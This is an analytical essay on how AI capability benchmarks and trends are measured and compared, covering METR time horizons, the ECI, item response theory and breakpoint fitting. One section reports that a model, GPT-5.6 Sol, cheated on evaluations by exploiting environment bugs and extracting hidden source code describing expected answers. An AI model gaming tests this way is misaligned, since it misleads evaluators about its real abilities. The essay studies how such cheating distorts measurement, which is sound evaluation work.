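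In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its original task suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It removed 15 tasks and added 73, which took the total from 170 to 228. The removed tasks were mostly confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. METR also revised the description or human completion time of 53 of the tasks it kept, so only 102 stayed unchanged. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and the other 26 times are estimates.

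METR re-measured 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed large changes to their scaffold, and some had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. These are some of the results, in minutes:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
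| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Opus 4.5's estimate rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. Its 95% interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes because the new suite has more long tasks.

The horizons of the oldest models in the table fell and those of the newer ones rose, so the trend became steeper. GPT-5's horizon is 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the old suite and 61 times on the new one. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, so estimated growth was about 26% faster. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time for the whole series since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weak evidence that the suites agree, because METR had no new measurements for models released before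 2023 and reused the old ones.

*METR Time Horizons*, an outside commentary, called the faster estimates of progress the most relevant news in the update. Since the models were the same, some of the extra speed came from the change in tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in their mix of difficulty, and so show a slightly different trend, which it accepts in exchange for a better suite. It also notes that the new doubling time lies within the old one's confidence interval. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes how much the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks.

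Mixing the versions can produce a growth figure that neither version gives alone. Taking GPT-5's horizon from the old suite and Opus 4.5's from the new one gives a 2.3-fold increase, compared with 2.1-fold on the old suite alone and 1.5-fold on the new suite alone.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the two changes, it ran several models in other combinations (again in minutes):

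| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | Not given | 320 |

For Opus 4.5, the new software lowered the time horizon by 19 minutes, and the new tasks then raised it by 50. For o3, the software lowered the horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 on the new ones. The intervals around all these figures are wide, but a more sensitive paired comparison of the task scores showed that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria on the old tasks. METR concludes that the software explains a relatively small share of the revisions. The table supports this conclusion for o3 and Opus 4.5, but GPT-4o is less clear because most of its fall occurred when only the software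 had changed.

### Corrections to the analysis

A series can also move when the models, the tasks and the answers all stay the same. METR models the chance that a model completes a task as

P = σ( β (log h − log t) ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is 50%.

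Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program mistakenly included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow. The strongest models succeed on most of the suite, so their curves cross 50% near the longest tasks, where there is little data to constrain them, and a shallower curve crosses at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, as METR (2026) explained that month, and changed those of earlier models less.

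Opus 4.5's original result shows how sensitive the 50% crossing point is to the curve's slope. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. A curve 10% steeper that still passed through 80% at 27 minutes would cross 50% at about 3 hours 53 minutes, 19% lower.

METR recomputed the horizons of all its models, so the corrected values remain comparable with each other but not with values recorded before March. The figures in the two tables above and the doubling times all come from January.

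Other defensible choices have effects as large as the mistake did, mostly on the model at the edge of the suite. In March that was Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR tried the following:

- Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success lowered the horizon to 9 hours. This is odd, because it is a better performance than the real one. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had forced the fitted curve to be shallow, which pushed the crossing point out.
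- Using only the private tasks lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a few public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at that type of task.
- Allowing for errors in the human times lowered it by roughly 25–40%, though METR is very unsure of this figure. The longest tasks in a noisy list are likely to be overestimates.

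Errors in human task times affect doubling times less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, probably because multiplying every human time by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

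An error that grows with task length would change the line's slope. If METR's harder tasks went to its faster workers, for example, the long tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR. The reanalysis also covers errors in the times and provides little evidence about the effect of task choice, which had shortened the doubling time by a fifth in January.

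### How one scoring rule moved a result from 11 hours to over 270

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 had a more basic problem: what to do when a model cheats. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task had ruled out, and METR caught it doing so more often than any public model it had tested with its simplest scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon under three rules:

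| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals a year and a half of progress.

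Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. It scores 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the evaluator excludes the tasks where it cheated. The curve crosses 50% at a different point under each rule. For a model this strong, the crossing falls among the longest tasks in the suite, where a small change in success on a few tasks moves it a long way.

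None of the rules measures what the model could have done honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would have failed every task it cheated on, while counting it as success assumes it would have solved them all. Leaving those runs out may also bias the result if models cheat mainly on tasks they can't solve, and in this case it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It also warns on its tracker that the current suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so the two larger figures can't be taken literally.

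Applying one rule for scoring cheating to every model in a series, as is usually advised, doesn't make the comparison fair if the models cheat at different rates. A new version that is just as capable as the old one but cheats more will get a lower horizon under METR's usual rule. Better detection would have the same effect, because the older model's unnoticed cheating still counts as success. The cleanest fix would be to repair the tasks so that cheating is impossible and then rerun both models. Until then, an evaluator can report both versions' horizons under each rule and check whether the newer one has the higher horizon under all of them.

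### FrontierMath's corrected problems

In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard maths problems. The revision dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, went from 50 problems to 43.

When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score on it was about 5%. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6% on the corrected set. Scores are comparable only within the same version of the problem set, so subtracting 5 from 97.6 is not a valid comparison. To get a comparable score for the best model of 2025, someone would have to run it on the corrected problems, or re-mark its old answers where only the answer key had changed.

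The correction can explain only a little of this gap. Suppose 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were impossible to answer correctly because of errors. A model that scored 5% on the original set would then have scored 5 / 0.58 ≈ 9% on the sound problems, still far below 97.6%. But a model that scored 50% on the original set would have scored 86% on the sound problems, so it could well be better than one that scored 70% on the corrected set. Unless some models have been run on both versions, only very large differences between old and new scores are good evidence of a difference in ability.

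### Item response theory

Item response theory is a statistical model that places test-takers and questions on one scale. Educational testers developed it to compare people who sat different versions of an exam. In its common form, the chance of a correct answer is

P = σ( a(θ − b) )

where θ is the ability of the test-taker, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. σ is the same S-shaped function as before. It turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When θ equals b, the chance is 50%. With a = 1, an ability one unit above the difficulty gives 73%, and two units above gives 88%. A computer program searches for the values of θ, a and b that best fit the whole table of results, including tables with many empty cells.

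The formula can also describe a whole test, if b stands for the test's overall difficulty and P for the expected score. Suppose that a = 1 for both an old and a new test, and that model X scores 73% on the old one and 27% on the new one:

θ_X − b_old = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

θ_X − b_new = ln(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ −1

Subtracting the second line from the first gives b_new − b_old = 2, so the new test is 2 units harder. Model Y took only the new test and scored 50%, so its ability equals b_new. Y is therefore 1 unit above X and 2 units above the old test's difficulty, so its expected score on the old test is σ(2), or about 88%.

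Comparing Y's score on the new test directly with X's score on the old one would have put Y 23 points behind. Adding the 46 points that X lost between the tests would have given Y 96% on the old test. That is too high because points get harder to win near the top, which the formula takes into account.

The 88% estimate can be no more accurate than the link between the old and new tests, which here depends on a single model, X. If each test has 100 questions, chance alone gives Y's expected old score a 95% interval of roughly 78% to 94%. With ten linking models like X, the interval narrows to about 83% to 92%.

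The link also depends on a, which measures how sharply a test separates models. If the new test separates them only half as sharply (a = 0.5), X's 27% puts it 2 units below the new test's difficulty instead of 1. Y is then 3 units above the old test's difficulty, so its expected score on the old test is 95%. Estimating a takes a second linking model of different ability, because comparing its scores with X's shows how quickly results on each test rise with ability.

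### How the ECI joins many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method to combine many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI treats each benchmark as a single item with its own difficulty and slope, and each model as having a single ability. A model's ECI score is that ability, rescaled.

The strongest and weakest models rarely share a useful benchmark, because current models get almost everything right on tests from 2023 and models from 2023 would get almost nothing right on current tests. But models from the years between scored in the middle range on both sets of tests, so their results link the two groups. These links let the index cover 2024, when its rise appears to have sped up, although few benchmarks stayed informative throughout. Each link adds some error, so the ability gap between two neighbouring models is more certain than the gap between the first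 and the last.

The ECI scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, contrast it with METR's measure, which is also a kind of item response theory. METR's formula has the same form, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, but the slope belongs to the AI model instead of the task. Human time gives the horizon a unit that people understand, but it limits METR to tasks with known human times. The ECI can include almost any benchmark, but its points are harder to interpret.

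### Whether the assumptions hold

All these links assume that one underlying ability drives the scores, that each question keeps the same difficulty, and that enough models scored in the middle range on both tests.

The assumption of one ability seems roughly right for ordinary benchmarks, since Ren and colleagues' single capability score captured much of the variation between chat models. It looks much weaker for tasks that call for judgement. METR's November 2026 update to its capability measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of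 the designs useful. If judgement improves more slowly than coding, adding judgement tasks to a suite changes the trend, and re-testing on the old tasks won't correct for that.

Conversions between scales have the same problem. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam compared such conversions with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. Models had an 80% success rate on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI (after Naam's own adjustment) and 9 minutes long at Google, so the conversions were too high by factors of 33 and 41.

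Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Real work is also messier than a test with automatic marking. But the conversion was already shaky, because METR had few reliable measurements of long tasks to extrapolate from.

METR also assumes that the time a task takes humans reflects its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. Their statistical model estimates each task's difficulty for AI from those results and uses human time only as a guide. Difficulty rose steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Allowing for the flat stretch also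 improved predictions on tasks they had left out of the fitting.

This may help explain why the two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57% of their horizons in January. Both were in or near the flat stretch, where a small change in measured ability changes the horizon a lot. Nguyen and Fithian's result means that equal numbers of doublings don't always represent equal gains in ability, though they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

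Question difficulty changes if answers leak into training data. Suppose that model X had seen some of the old test and would have scored 62% instead of 73% without that exposure. The new test is then only 1.5 units harder, and model Y's expected score on the old one falls from 88% to 82%. Contamination in the linking models therefore inflates the estimated old-test scores of models that took only the new test. When METR recalculated 50% horizons using only private tasks, they generally changed by only 5–10%, and some models did better, so leaked answers probably haven't distorted most of the series. The exception is Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%.

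Overlap between the old and new tests tends to be smallest for the models people most want to compare. METR has no Time Horizon 1.1 results for models from before 2023, and the suite has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models. A model that gets everything right on a test could be slightly above its difficulty or far above it, so its score is almost no help in linking that test to another. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by introducing the new test before the old one saturates, while several models of different strength still score between about 20% and 80% on both.

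## Telling a one-off jump from a faster trend

Once scores are comparable over time, an analyst can ask whether progress has sped up. When a new model is released and scores well above the old trend, the analyst can't yet tell whether progress has become faster or has jumped once and will continue at the old rate.

### How analysts choose a breakpoint

A breakpoint is the date at which a fitted trend line may change its level or slope. Epoch AI searched for one in the ECI. It began with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and kept only those that set a new record, which left 17 points. It then fitted

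y = a + bt + d × max(0, t − t0)

where b is the growth per year before the break at t0, and b + d is the growth after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for t0 in the middle 80% of the period. For each one it found the a, b and d that gave the smallest sum of squared errors, and it kept the date with the smallest sum of all. That date was 8 April 2024. Growth was 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

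A search like this always returns a best date, even if the trend never changed. The bent line includes the straight one as a special case (d = 0), so it can never fit worse, and with thousands of dates to try, a bend at some of them will match the random scatter. Suppose 17 evenly spaced scores scatter at random around a straight line. A standard test for a bend at a date chosen in advance gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the analyst runs the same test at the best-fitting date instead, the false-alarm rate rises to roughly 20%.

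Epoch AI compared the bent and straight lines with two measures, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria. Both reward a close fit and penalise every number that the analyst had to estimate:

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln(n)

RSS is the sum of squared errors, n is the number of points, and k is the number of estimated quantities, which is two for the straight line and four for the bent one, including the date of the bend. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. The bend reduced AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, which means it removed about 42% of the squared error. If the points were evenly spaced and the errors independent, a straight trend would produce an improvement this large about 4% of the time when the date is chosen by searching, and less than 1% of the time when it is fixed in advance. Record scores don't really satisfy those assumptions, since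 each one has to beat the last, so the 4% is only a rough guide.

When Epoch AI resampled its data 2,000 times, the bent line fit better than a straight one by AIC in 90% of the samples and by BIC in about 80%. This suggests that the bend doesn't depend on one or two models, but it doesn't show how often a straight trend would produce an apparent bend. The 90% ranges from the resampling were 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier growth, 13 to 18 for the later growth, 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio between them, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend. So there is fairly good evidence of a speed-up, but its size and date are much less certain.

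### A jump that looks like a bend

Epoch AI's equation has no term for a one-off jump, because the two lines have to meet at the breakpoint. If the series did jump, the fit can only represent this as a change of slope. In the following example, scores rise by 2 points every month, with a single extra jump of 6 points in month 6:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
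| Score | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 50 | 58 | 60 | 62 |
| Best fit with lines that meet | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 51.8 | 55.6 | 59.4 | 63.2 |

The best fit bends in month 4, two months before anything changed, and its slope rises from 2 points a month to 3.8. If the old rate continues, the score in month 12 will be 70, but the fitted line predicts 78.4.

Something similar may have affected the ECI result. Epoch AI says the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the fitted break and after the end of the 90% range for the break's date. A jump caused by reasoning models could make the fitted date too early in this way.

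The record scores themselves suggest both a burst and a faster rate afterwards:

| Period | Record ECI score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 125.8 to 127.3 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo to o1 (December 2024) | 127.3 to 142.3 | 22 |
| o1 to Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 142.3 to 154.0 | 13 |

After the burst of 2024, the record rose by about 13 points a year, which is less than the fitted 15.5 but about one and a half times the 8.3 of the earlier period. This comparison is rough, because the dividing dates come from looking at the data and some of the scores are very uncertain (GPT-4's 95% interval runs from about 115 to 133). Reasoning models can't account for the whole burst, because five of its 15 points came within six weeks in spring 2024, when Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro overtook GPT-4 Turbo.

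### Predicting scores that the curve hasn't seen

Epoch AI's first analysis compared a bent line only with a straight one, so it couldn't rule out that progress had been speeding up gradually all along. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) compared eight curves on four measures of capability.

The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI built the maths and WeirdML indices with item response theory, as it does the ECI. These were the curves:

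| Curve | Formula | How progress behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump and a new rate |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break chosen by BIC | Constant rate, with at most one change |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up steadily |
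| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p, with p > 1 | Speeds up, depending on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Speeds up in proportion to its own rate |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t0 − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit past scores well and still be useless for forecasting. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the early part of a series, at least four or five points, and measured how far its predictions were from the later scores. It then added the next point, refitted the curve, and repeated this to the end of the series. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

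Epoch AI found both a jump and a faster trend on three of the four measures: the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. For these three, the reasoning split did best overall. Reasoning models started above the trend for other models, and their line was about two to three times as steep.

This is better evidence than the bent line, but it has two weaknesses. The forecasting test for the ECI started in June 2024, so its predictions cover less than two years, enough for only three separate six-month periods. The reasoning split also relies on hindsight, because someone forecasting in June 2024 couldn't have known that a new kind of model would appear in September and need its own line.

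Epoch AI also couldn't determine which shape is right. It dropped one point at a time from the data (or one block of days at a time, for daily data) to see whether the ranking of the curves changed. On each single measure, several of the smoothly accelerating curves did about as well as the reasoning split. Their forecasts differ, though, because progress continues at its new rate with two straight lines but keeps getting faster with an exponential curve.

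WeirdML showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fitted its scores best. This may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in recent training. Epoch AI might also have missed a real change, because the series has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mainly of programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train on large numbers of problems. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without automatic checks, which the four measures don't cover.

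### Claude Mythos Preview and its 61 days

Both of Epoch AI's analyses had more than a year of scores after the change. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to measure a speed-up with far fewer, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It calculated a score for each of its models on the AECI, its own version of the index, and fitted one line before a breakpoint and one after it. Dividing the later slope by the earlier one gives what Anthropic calls the slope ratio. It tried three breakpoints, at the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. These are two of the fits:

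| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

With the break at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only model after it. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 61 days later. At 67.4 points a year, the fitted line rises by 67.4 × 61/365 ≈ 11.3 points in that time. If Anthropic had announced exactly the same model on another date, the rise would have been the same but the slope would not:

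| Time between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Points per year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 135 | 8.6 |
| 2 months (actual) | 67 | 4.3 |
| 4 months | 34 | 2.1 |
| 8 months | 17 | 1.1 |

A two-month delay would have halved the new slope, and a six-month delay would have left almost no speed-up. Placing the break at Opus 4.5 gives a much lower ratio because the later line then covers four and a half months and also has to pass close to Opus 4.6.

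An error in the score also distorts the slope more over a short period. If Mythos Preview's score were 3 points too high, the slope would be too high by 18 points a year when measured over two months, but by only 3 points a year when measured over a full year. Anthropic says the score's error bars are quite large because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well.

Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and of models to see how far the ratio moved. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. It concluded that the trend had bent upwards, by an amount that varied a lot with the method, but said it did not know whether future models would continue the faster trend.

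No check on the existing data could have told it that, because a single point can't distinguish a jump from a steeper slope. On the scale that Anthropic used later that month, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend. That could be a lasting jump of 5.8 points, or two months of a slope steeper by about 35 points a year. Only later models could tell the two apart:

| Months after Opus 4.6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
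|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points above the old trend after a jump | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Points above the old trend on a steeper slope | 5.8 | 11.6 | 17.4 | 34.8 |

### What the next models showed

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out nine days after Mythos Preview. It was 1.0 point above the trend that Anthropic had fitted through Opus 4.6, which is within the usual scatter. Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was larger. On that view, the Opus models had kept improving at their old rate, and the move to a larger model had produced a one-off gain.

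Opus 4.7 counts against the idea that every new Claude model was now improving at the rate implied by the 4.28. It doesn't rule out some speed-up in progress, because it was a smaller model and nine days is too short for Mythos Preview to have helped much in developing it.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times larger. Such a leap brings future gains forward, but a developer can't make one every two months.

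By July, Claude Opus 5 had caught up with the Mythos model. It scored 162.1 on the AECI, compared with 161 for Claude Fable, a public version of Mythos, according to Zvi in *Claude Opus 5*. It was the first Opus model on the higher Mythos trend rather than the older, lower one. Since a later model repeated the gain, it wasn't a measurement fluke. But at a rate of 67 points a year, scores would have risen about 20 points between April and late July, and released models appear to have gained far less. Their scores through late July fit a lasting jump, or a moderate increase in the rate, much better than a fourfold increase in the rate.

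The same process took longer with METR's time horizons. METR had only six data points when it first suggested that progress had sped up in 2024, and *METR Time Horizons* calls that estimate pretty speculative. METR's January 2026 update supported the faster rate, though partly because the tasks had changed.

### One company's trend and the whole field's

Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ECI, because most of its benchmarks are internal and only a few link its models to other companies'. Ramez Naam tried to convert them and estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the public scale, which Todd describes as on trend.

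The estimate is probably a little high. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, abstatisticalconsulting explains that Anthropic set the scale of the first AECI by the wrong model. Epoch AI fixes the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points, but Anthropic gave that score to the improved model it later released under the same name. Anthropic corrected this in the system card for Opus 4.7. Todd reports that Naam's conversion didn't fully allow for the mistake. The mistake doesn't affect the slope ratios, since shifting or stretching the whole scale changes both slopes in the same proportion.

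Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's trend and roughly on the public one, even though Naam's figure comes from Anthropic's own scores. This is possible because Anthropic's trend covers only its own models, while the public trend follows the best model from any company. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro held the public record at 154.0, and Opus 4.5 was 4 points behind. At 15.5 points a year, the record would have reached about 160 by the time Mythos Preview appeared.

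Anthropic could therefore have gained about 4 points by catching up with the leader, which is a large part of its 5.8-point excess, though the comparison is rough because the scales differ. Catching up is a one-time gain, so if it explains most of the jump, the field as a whole may not have sped up in April 2026.

The two indices also differ in content. Todd says he couldn't get a clear explanation of the difference, but his best guess is that Anthropic's has more coding and agentic tasks (ones a model carries out over many steps by itself), while maths has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's. If so, a model that improved mainly at coding would look more exceptional on Anthropic's.

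### Which models count, and when

Epoch AI's first analysis and Anthropic's slope ratio both use only models that set a new record. This makes sense for tracking the best model, because releasing ten small, cheap models doesn't make a company's best model worse. But it discards information. Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so the slope calculation excluded it, even though it was the best early evidence on whether the faster rate applied to other models.

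Luck also inflates record scores, as it does the best of several scaffold scores, and the effect grows with the number of models. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, going from three equally good models a year to twelve would raise the record by about 1.6 points on average without any progress.

Epoch AI's April report dealt with this by preparing the data in four ways. The first used only record-setting models, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two gave the record a value for every day, so that a run of frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. One of these kept the record flat between releases, and the other drew a straight line from each record to the next. The main conclusions were the same for all four, so counting only records is unlikely to have created the acceleration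 of 2024.

Developers also decide when to release a model, and an index of public models records only the release date. Moving a few releases by a month or two makes little difference to a trend that lasts several years, but it could have completely changed the result for Mythos Preview. Zvi thinks Anthropic probably evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than its other models, which would make the announcement date a particularly poor guide to when the model reached its level of capability.

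A change in the usual delay between finishing a model and releasing it can look like a change in the rate of progress. If a developer shortens this delay from six months to three over the course of a year, the public scores will show 15 months of progress in 12, an apparent speed-up of 25% even if research is no faster than before. If a developer starts holding its best models back for longer, progress will look slower.

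Adding unreleased models avoids this problem, and here it changed the conclusion. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the public models alone could still be read as a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate, but that this reading fails once the unreleased models are included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, with those models included, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's scores had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. Few outsiders can do this calculation because they depend on the developer for the unreleased models' scores.

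A ratio of two rates also makes ordinary progress look fast when the earlier rate is unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. The ECI has the same weakness, because the period before its 2024 break includes the 13 months in which the record rose by only 1.5 points.

### The scale, and errors that indices share

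A trend can be straight on one scale and curved on another. A time horizon that goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours in equal periods is speeding up if we count hours and steady if we count doublings. Analysts can at least give reasons for choosing hours or doublings. ECI has no natural unit, so a rise from 140 to 150 may not be as large an improvement as a rise from 130 to 140. If the later ten points represent less progress than the earlier ten, some of the measured acceleration comes from the scale.

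Epoch AI accepts that an ECI value on its own is "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on individual benchmarks. Readers can use these curves to see what a model with 150 points can typically do, but not to determine whether equal numbers of points are equal amounts of progress, since the benchmark scores have no natural unit either.

Another check is whether a measure with a different unit also sped up. METR's time horizons did, by 40% from October 2024 in Epoch AI's first analysis. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in that scale, between about 2 and 30 minutes, doesn't explain the speedup. The best models passed 30 minutes in late 2024, which should have slowed horizon growth.

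Agreement between the two measures is only limited confirmation. For Anthropic's models, abstatisticalconsulting found that AECI scores explain more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's 50% horizons. Measures that agree so closely are unlikely both to be wrong because of separate mistakes, such as a bug in one organisation's software, but they could easily share a mistake, because both rely on tasks that a computer can mark. If developers began to train much harder on such tasks in 2024, both measures would rise faster, whether or not models were improving faster at other work. Infobae reports that METR gives the same warning about its figure of 1.9, which may overstate the real improvement.

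Test makers can also introduce a shared error, because they tend to write new tests around what current models can almost do. Such tests are sensitive to the abilities improving fastest at the time. A measure based on different work would help with both problems, but another index of the same kind wouldn't. Of Epoch AI's four measures, only WeirdML came close to being based on different work, and it was also the only one that showed no acceleration.

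## Assigning a faster trend to a cause

A fitted breakpoint gives the date and size of a speed-up, but not its cause. A fast-growing AI company usually adds computing power, staff, data and AI tools at once, and any of these could make its models improve faster. The most thorough attempt to separate them is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

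### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a combined effort of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees. According to the METR report, as quoted by Zvi, they also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training in each domain, headcount, measures of algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

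These are the figures around METR's estimate that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025:

| Ratio of the new rate to the old one | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | Anthropic's estimate in the Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest unreleased models |
| 1.9 | METR's estimate with those models added |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95% interval around 1.9 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The estimates from other reasonable ways of doing the analysis |
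| 1.4 | The estimate when METR included models from all developers |
| 1.3 to 3 | The range of true values that would not surprise METR |

Three unreleased models account for the rise from 1.7 to 1.9. They finished training in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express. They come at the end of the series, where a few high scores can make a fitted line much steeper. Using release dates for older models and training dates for the newest ones would create the same false speed-up as a shorter release delay.

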